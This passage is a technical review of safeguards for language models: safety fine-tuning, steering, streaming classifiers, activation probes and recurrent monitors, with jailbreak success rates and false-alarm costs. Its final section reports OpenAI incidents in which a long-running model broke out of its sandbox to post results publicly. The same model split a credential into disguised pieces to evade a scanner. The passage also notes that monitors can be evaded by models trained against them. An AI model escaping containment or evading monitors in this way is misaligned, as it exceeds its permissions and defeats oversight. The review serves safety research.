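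The ReLU function keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If $w \cdot h_i + b$ is 1.5 at one token and −0.3 at the next, the software adds $1.5\,\alpha z$ at the first and nothing at the second. To train the gate and the vector, the researchers measured how a prompt asking for the concept changed the generator's activations, and trained the supervisor to reproduce that change.

At layer 20, A-PSR scored 0.871 on the smaller generator and 1.120 on the larger one, higher than both prompting and LoRA. The same method with a constant strength scored 0.783 and 1.053, so adjusting the strength at each token helped. The gate reads only the current activation and has no memory, and the researchers did not test a recurrent version. On the smaller generator, A-PSR's answers were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

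*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such side effects more widely. It tested 23 methods, including A-PSR, LoRA and full fine-tuning, and measured knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks as well as fluency. Any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage elsewhere. On prompts unlike the training data, steering often kept its effect, but relevance and fluency suffered more than on familiar prompts.

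The fine-tuning scores may also be too low. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914 for LoRA on Gemma-2-2B, compared with about 0.64 in *AxBench*. That is higher than A-PSR's 0.871, though the numbers come from separate experiments. The newer study chose from four learning rates for each concept, using results from the other 499 concepts. Careful hyperparameter tuning may therefore matter as much as the choice between steering and fine-tuning.

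The same seems to be true of steering with sparse autoencoders. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) nearly tripled the *AxBench* score by choosing features according to their effect on the output. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labelled data to choose features and came close to the original LoRA score, but not to the prompting score.

Like FUDGE's tasks, these experiments score a generator on including something rather than avoiding it, so they are weak evidence about safety limits. Even A-PSR's best average score was 1.12 out of 2, far too low for reliable enforcement.

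### Adding a supervisor to a safety-trained model

The best evidence on harmful text comes from Anthropic, which put supervisors around its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two language models used as classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other reads the response token by token and can stop it. Both are transformers without a fixed-size recurrent state, and they read text rather than the generator's activations. The researchers trained them on synthetic conversations generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

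The researchers invited people to attack a prototype with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They then ran a random tenth of those prompts on several versions of the system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safety training.

| System | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Generator without safety training | about 16% |
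| Generator with safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low probably because attackers had reworded their questions so much that even an unprotected generator often failed to give the details they wanted. Safety training made little difference to these prompts, while the classifiers stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the prototype also refused roughly 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a real service. An improved version refused about 1.74% and had a lower attack success rate, although the attackers had not designed their prompts to beat it.

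A second experiment had a more realistic false-alarm rate. Sharma and colleagues trained new classifiers on questions about chemical weapons and used them to guard Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the system with 5,681 attacks built with techniques absent from the classifiers' training data. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased the computation needed for each response by 23.7%.

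These results strongly support adding a supervisor to a generator that already has safety training. They don't show that a supervisor could replace the training, because the researchers did not include a comparison with a generator that has classifiers but no safety training.

These results don't show that fine-tuning is inherently weak. The researchers discarded any attack that failed against a model without safety training, so the 86% figure applies to selected attacks, not typical harmful requests. They also trained the classifiers on a large specialised dataset that included machine-written attacks. A fair test would fine-tune a copy of the generator on the same data and compare it with the classifier-guarded generator at equal refusal rates.

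Cunningham and colleagues then compared newer supervisors with the original design. Their production system starts with the linear probe described earlier. Because the probe uses a moving average, this system is the closest of Anthropic's systems to a recurrent supervisor. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model also checks the exchange, and the software combines the two scores.

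People again searched for prompts that would extract dangerous information. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The table gives each supervisor's compute relative to that of the original design, not the generator.

| Supervisor | Relative cost | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in real traffic |
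|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, with separate checks of prompt and response | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

If the original design still added about 24% to the generator's compute, the probe system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the generators and classifiers changed between the two papers. The reduction is still large, and the probe system didn't refuse more often than the original design.

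The ranking by vulnerabilities is less certain. People found 13 in the original system over 695,000 attempts and one in the probe system over 198,000. At the original rate, they would have found three or four in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one is encouraging but could be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and some of the improvement may have come from better safety training in the newer ones. Cunningham and colleagues think this training probably made little difference between the first two systems, because the earlier paper found that robustness depended mostly on the classifiers.

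None of these supervisors made the generator completely safe. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a field, for the two-stage system without a probe. They needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How long the protection lasts

Fine-tuning stores a limit in the generator's weights, where later training can weaken it. Heyman and Vandeputte note that this can happen by accident when someone trains the model for another task. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a chat model on clinical notes could weaken its refusals. The choice of safety examples may affect how well the limit survives. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trains generators on varied explanations of why a request is harmful, rather than on stock refusals, and compares safety before and after further fine-tuning.

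Unlike fine-tuning, adding a supervisor leaves the generator's weights unchanged. Further training of the generator doesn't change the supervisor's weights either, so a supervisor that reads only text can keep working afterward. One that reads activations is more likely to fail, because the new training can make the activations differ from those it was trained on.

*HyperSafe* (2026) makes a new supervisor for each fine-tuned version of a generator. It records a sample of that version's activations, and a second network uses the sample to predict the weights of a small safety classifier. The classifier judges prompts and doesn't need to follow the response token by token. This method avoids training each classifier from scratch, but it also shows that an activation-based supervisor may need replacing whenever the generator's weights change.

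Whoever runs the generator can remove the supervisor. If a company hosts the generator on its own servers, users can't switch the supervisor off, and the company can keep it running even for customers who fine-tune the generator. If the weights are public, anyone can run the generator without the supervisor. A determined user can get past either safeguard, but safety fine-tuning is harder to remove from public weights because doing so takes examples and computing power, while removing a supervisor may take only a change to the surrounding software.

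Developers need to be careful about using a supervisor's scores as a training signal, because generators trained against a monitor can learn to evade detection.

### When to use each approach

Fine-tuning makes most sense when the developer has good examples of the desired behaviour and wants a complete answer rather than an interrupted one. It doesn't require running a second network. Li and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2 suggest that fine-tuning teaches most individual rules better than FUDGE does.

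Safety fine-tuning can weaken unrelated abilities. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that it often reduced models' reasoning ability on difficult science and mathematics questions. The safety gains also depended heavily on the dataset. In one case, a model's score on explicit content fell from 0.52 to 0.49 after training meant to make it safer.

A supervisor is a better choice than fine-tuning when the rules change often or the developer needs direct control over false alarms. Sharma and colleagues could move from weapons in general to chemical weapons by rewriting the list of topics and training new classifiers, without changing the generator. A supervisor that only stops text also leaves every response that scores below its threshold unchanged.

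Getting past a supervisor can also make the answer less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks that hide a request in fragments and disguise the response. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its score fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The difference between the two suggests that a better disguise might reduce accuracy less.

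For a company that hosts its own model, the evidence favours using both fine-tuning and a supervisor. Suppose users make 1,000 harmful requests, the fine-tuned generator answers 100 of them, and the supervisor stops 95% of those answers, so five get through. If the supervisor had to work alone at the same detection rate, 50 would. The benefit is smaller if disguised requests that get past the generator also tend to get past the supervisor, so it helps if the two rely on different information. Cunningham and colleagues found this when combining supervisors. The errors of a probe and a separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, and together the probe and classifier stopped more attacks.

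False alarms also add up. If the generator wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests and the supervisor stops another 0.4%, users lose 1.4% of the answers they should have received. A developer who adds a supervisor may therefore be able to train the generator to be less cautious, but should first measure how often the combined system refuses requests and how often attacks on it succeed.

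## Running a supervisor in service: false alarms, delay and cost

A supervisor in service has to check every response, and nearly all of them are harmless, so a false-alarm rate or delay that looks negligible in a benchmark can affect many more users than the violations do. Zibakhsh and colleagues measured detection, delay and cost together, but none of the supervisors they tested has a recurrent state.

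### A guard, a probe and an adapter on the same generator

The generator was Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to run on a personal device. Zibakhsh and colleagues compared their own supervisor, ToRA, with two alternatives:

- The guard, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a separate transformer that reads the text and classifies every token. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), who introduced it in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, made it flag a response only after two consecutive suspicious tokens. The version in this test was the same size as the generator.
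- The probe, which Ant Group introduced in *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), is a small stateless classifier. It reads the generator's activations at three layers.
- ToRA runs the upper half of the generator's layers a second time for each token, with small trained changes to the weights.

The researchers tested each supervisor at the 5% and 1% false-alarm limits described earlier, on 813 unsafe responses in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The delay in the table is the number of tokens from the start of the unsafe passage to the flag.

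| | Guard | Probe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, 5% limit | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Median delay, 5% limit | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Detection rate, 1% limit | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay, 1% limit | 17 tokens | 12 tokens | 8.3 tokens |
| Added time per token | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Added memory for a text of 8,000 tokens | 2,049 MiB | 6.3 MiB | 9.3 MiB |

ToRA detected almost as much as the guard and slowed generation far less. The generator wrote 336 tokens per second by itself, 325 with ToRA and 181 with the guard. When a GPU serves one user, it spends most of each step loading the generator's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units are mostly idle. Once a weight is loaded, ToRA uses it for both the generator and the supervisor, so the extra arithmetic takes little time.

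This advantage may shrink on a server that handles many users at once, because such a server leaves less capacity idle. The guard's relative overhead is also unusually high here because the guard is as large as the generator. It would be much lower with a generator 100 times the guard's size.

The stricter limit reduced every supervisor's detection rate by more than 20 percentage points and delayed their flags. ToRA's delay may be shorter partly because it flags a response after one suspicious token, while the guard requires two.

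The ranking also depends on the test. The guard's developers created this test collection, and ToRA learned where harm begins from the guard's labels, so the collection may favour both over the probe. On a benchmark from the probe's developers, the probe did best, ranking an unsafe response above a safe one 98.6% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the guard and 92.8% for ToRA. But the language model that labelled that benchmark had also labelled the probe's training data.

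With thresholds set to limit false alarms to 1%, all three methods exceeded the limit on a separate set of safe responses. The guard flagged 1.9%, the probe 1.3% and ToRA 1.8%. With thresholds set for a 5% limit, only the probe stayed within it, flagging 4.8% of the same responses, compared with 8.6% for the guard and 8.3% for ToRA.

### Why most stops are mistaken

Suppose a service produces a million responses, of which 1,000 are unsafe. With ToRA's detection rate of 59.5% and a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, the service would stop 595 unsafe responses and 9,990 safe ones, so about 94% of the responses it stopped would be safe.

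Better detection would barely change this. A supervisor that caught all 1,000 unsafe responses would still be wrong in 91% of its stops if its false-alarm rate stayed the same. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, or one safe response in 1,700, for half of the stops to be correct at ToRA's detection rate. At the 1.8% false-alarm rate that ToRA had on new text, 97% of the stops would be mistakes.

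Measurements on ordinary traffic suggest that a 1% false-alarm rate is hard to achieve for a supervisor that covers many kinds of harm. *PGuard* flagged an average of 2.32% to 2.80% of responses across two collections, depending on the variant and the generator. It flagged only 0.14% to 0.24% of responses to Alpaca's plain instructions, but 4.43% to 5.44% of those in WildChat's real conversations. The researchers treat both collections as harmless, but some WildChat responses are probably unsafe, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower. Even so, a developer who tested only on text like Alpaca would badly underestimate how often the supervisor would interrupt real users.

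For comparison, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 1.03% of the same responses on average. Anthropic's production system with a probe refused only 0.05% of its traffic, but it covers a much narrower range of harm.

Memory seems to reduce false alarms. *PGuard* also tested harmless responses to requests that sound dangerous. The GRU variant flagged 4.5% of them with Qwen3-8B and 4.4% with Qwen3.5-9B, while the stateless variant flagged 7.1% and 6.4%. The GRU variant also raised fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic, but the difference was only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

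### Checking flagged text again

A service can reduce these mistakes by running a second, slower check on flagged responses, as Anthropic's two-stage system does. Suppose the service's second check confirms 95% of the unsafe responses it receives and clears 99% of the safe ones. The last row of the table uses ToRA's higher detection rate at the 5% limit.

| | Unsafe responses stopped | Safe responses stopped | Mistaken share of stops | Responses checked twice |
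|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only, 1% false alarms | 595 | 9,990 | 94% | 0 |
| First check at 1%, then second check | 565 | 100 | 15% | 10,585 |
| First check at 5%, then second check | 794 | 500 | 39% | 50,786 |

The second check can't recover anything the first one missed, so adding it without changing the first threshold slightly lowers detection. Detection improves if the first check flags more responses for the second to review. The arrangement in the last row does this, and it stops about a third more unsafe responses than the first check alone, with 95% fewer mistaken stops. The second classifier, which needs more compute, still reads only about 5% of the responses.

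The second check would probably clear fewer than 99% of the safe responses it receives, because the first check sends it the ones that look most harmful. *PGuard* tested this arrangement with YuFeng-XGuard as the second check. YuFeng-XGuard cleared only about three quarters of the Alpaca responses that PGuard flagged, reducing the flagged share from 0.215% to 0.056%, or 16 responses.

YuFeng-XGuard flagged 0.144% of all the Alpaca responses, but 26% of those that *PGuard* had flagged, about 180 times the overall rate. Unless many of these responses were unsafe, the two systems were making many of the same mistakes. Developers therefore need to measure the second check's error rate on text that the first has flagged. Using its error rate on ordinary text would make the combination look much better than it is.

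The researchers also ran both checks on the small set of jailbreak responses described earlier. The share of flags that were correct rose from 95% to 100%, but the detection rate stayed at 86.4%.

### What a recurrent state costs

The best measurements of a recurrent supervisor's running cost also come from *PGuard*. The researchers attached it to Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a generator with 122 billion parameters, and sent eight requests at a time. The prompts had 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and the responses 512. The supervisor reduced the number of tokens produced per second by 0.82% to 2.26%:

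| Variant | Loss of output speed | Memory for each response, per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless | 0.82% to 1.18% | none |
| GRU | 1.41% to 1.65% | 0.0017 MiB |
| Moving averages | 2.11% to 2.26% | 0.070 MiB |

The GRU's memory therefore reduced speed by about half a percentage point. The reduction is small because the GRU reads activations that the generator has already computed and does the same small calculation at every token. Its state takes up less than 2 kilobytes. In Zibakhsh and colleagues' test, the transformer guard stored 910 MiB of vectors for earlier tokens in a text of about 8,000 tokens, so each new token took up more than 60 times as much memory as the GRU's entire state.

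Much of the remaining slowdown comes from coordination, because the GPU has to launch many small operations and the generator may have to wait while the software copies a risk score to the main processor. In separate tests with the GRU variant, copying the scores in the background reduced the slowdown on the 122-billion-parameter generator from 3.21% to 1.29%.

The supervisor can also calculate a score only every few tokens. It still updates its state at every token, so if it scores every ten tokens, the score at token 20 also takes account of tokens 11 to 19. A ten-token interval avoids 90% of the scoring calculations but can delay a flag by up to nine tokens. Scoring at intervals reduced the GRU's loss of speed from 1.29% to 0.92% on the largest generator, and by 0.26 and 0.66 percentage points on two smaller ones.

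Savings this small are hard to measure. The GRU variant's loss was 0.92% in these tests but 1.65% in the main ones, although the generator, prompt length and response length were the same. On another generator, the stateless variant appeared to make the system nearly 1% faster. The overhead is clearly low, but differences of half a percentage point may be noise.

The overhead also depends on the load and the generator. When the researchers pushed a GPU to its limit, the GRU variant added 3.6% to the cost of serving text, while a second large guard model could raise the total cost to 2.7 times the original. The probe's developers report an overhead below 0.5% with the generator Ling-3.0-flash, whereas Zibakhsh and colleagues measured 1.2% to 1.7% with Qwen3-0.6B. The overhead is probably higher with Qwen3-0.6B partly because a small generator takes less time per token, so the same extra work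 is a larger share of the total.

These figures do not include training. *PGuard* has to choose layers again and train a new supervisor for each generator, even within the same model family.

### What the user sees

Mishra and colleagues point out that when a supervisor stops a response midway, some of the harmful text may already be on the screen. At the 1% limit in Zibakhsh and colleagues' test, a typical flag came 8 tokens (about six words) into the unsafe passage with ToRA and 17 tokens (about a dozen words) into it with the guard.

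Wei and colleagues designed their recurrent supervisor to check each token before releasing it, so the token that triggers the flag never appears. But the supervisor can't remove earlier tokens that it classified as harmless when it released them.

A service can hide more of the unsafe passage by always holding back the most recent text. A buffer of 20 tokens would have covered the median delay of all three supervisors in Zibakhsh and colleagues' test, so it would have hidden the whole passage in at least half of the unsafe responses the supervisors detected. At 50 tokens per second, it would delay the text by 0.4 seconds. Releasing only complete, checked sentences, as *SentGuard* does, usually takes longer, but the text never breaks off mid-sentence. *SentGuard* also argues that token-by-token checks cause frequent false alarms, especially when a model writes out long reasoning.

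Another option is to have the generator rewrite flagged text. Zhao and colleagues combined their streaming guard with CARE, a method that keeps 40 tokens in a buffer. When the guard flags something, the software discards the recent text and prompts the generator to write a safer continuation, up to five times. With Qwen3-4B as the generator, the share of responses that a larger model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, or from 43.8% to 72.0% when the generator wrote out its reasoning first. The larger model also rated the responses as better written than before.

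Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens without written reasoning and 101 with it. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so ordinary users would probably wait less. This approach makes false alarms much less disruptive, because the user still gets a complete answer after a short wait. However, about one response in seven was still unsafe even in the better case, so the approach does not strictly enforce limits.

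### Pausing a model that works for hours

False alarms and delays have different consequences when the generator does a long task on a computer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when the company let staff use a model designed to work without supervision for very long periods.

In one case, the model was instructed to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running. It stated in its reasoning that this was to get around the scanner.

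The second case is a good practical argument for giving a monitor memory. The credential never appeared in one piece, so a monitor that checked each action separately could have approved every step. A monitor with a record of earlier actions had a better chance of detecting what they were leading to.

OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on these incidents. It also trained the model to retain its instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. If the monitor flags a possible attempt to get around a limit, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can review what happened and let the work continue. OpenAI then restored limited internal access.

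A false alarm does less harm if it pauses the model than if it stops it, because a paused model can pick up where it left off. The user in effect does the second check. This only works if users look carefully at each alert, and they may not do so if they want the task finished and have already dismissed several false alarms.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that all the actions they missed were of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing its account.

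These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence about the monitor. OpenAI gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or running cost. It had also retrained the model as well as adding the monitor, so the improvement may have come from either change. In the replays, the model did not always attempt the same actions again. OpenAI does not explain how the monitor keeps track of a session, so the monitor could have a recurrent state or reread the whole record. The company describes the first version as deliberately conservative and says it is still working to reduce unnecessary interruptions.
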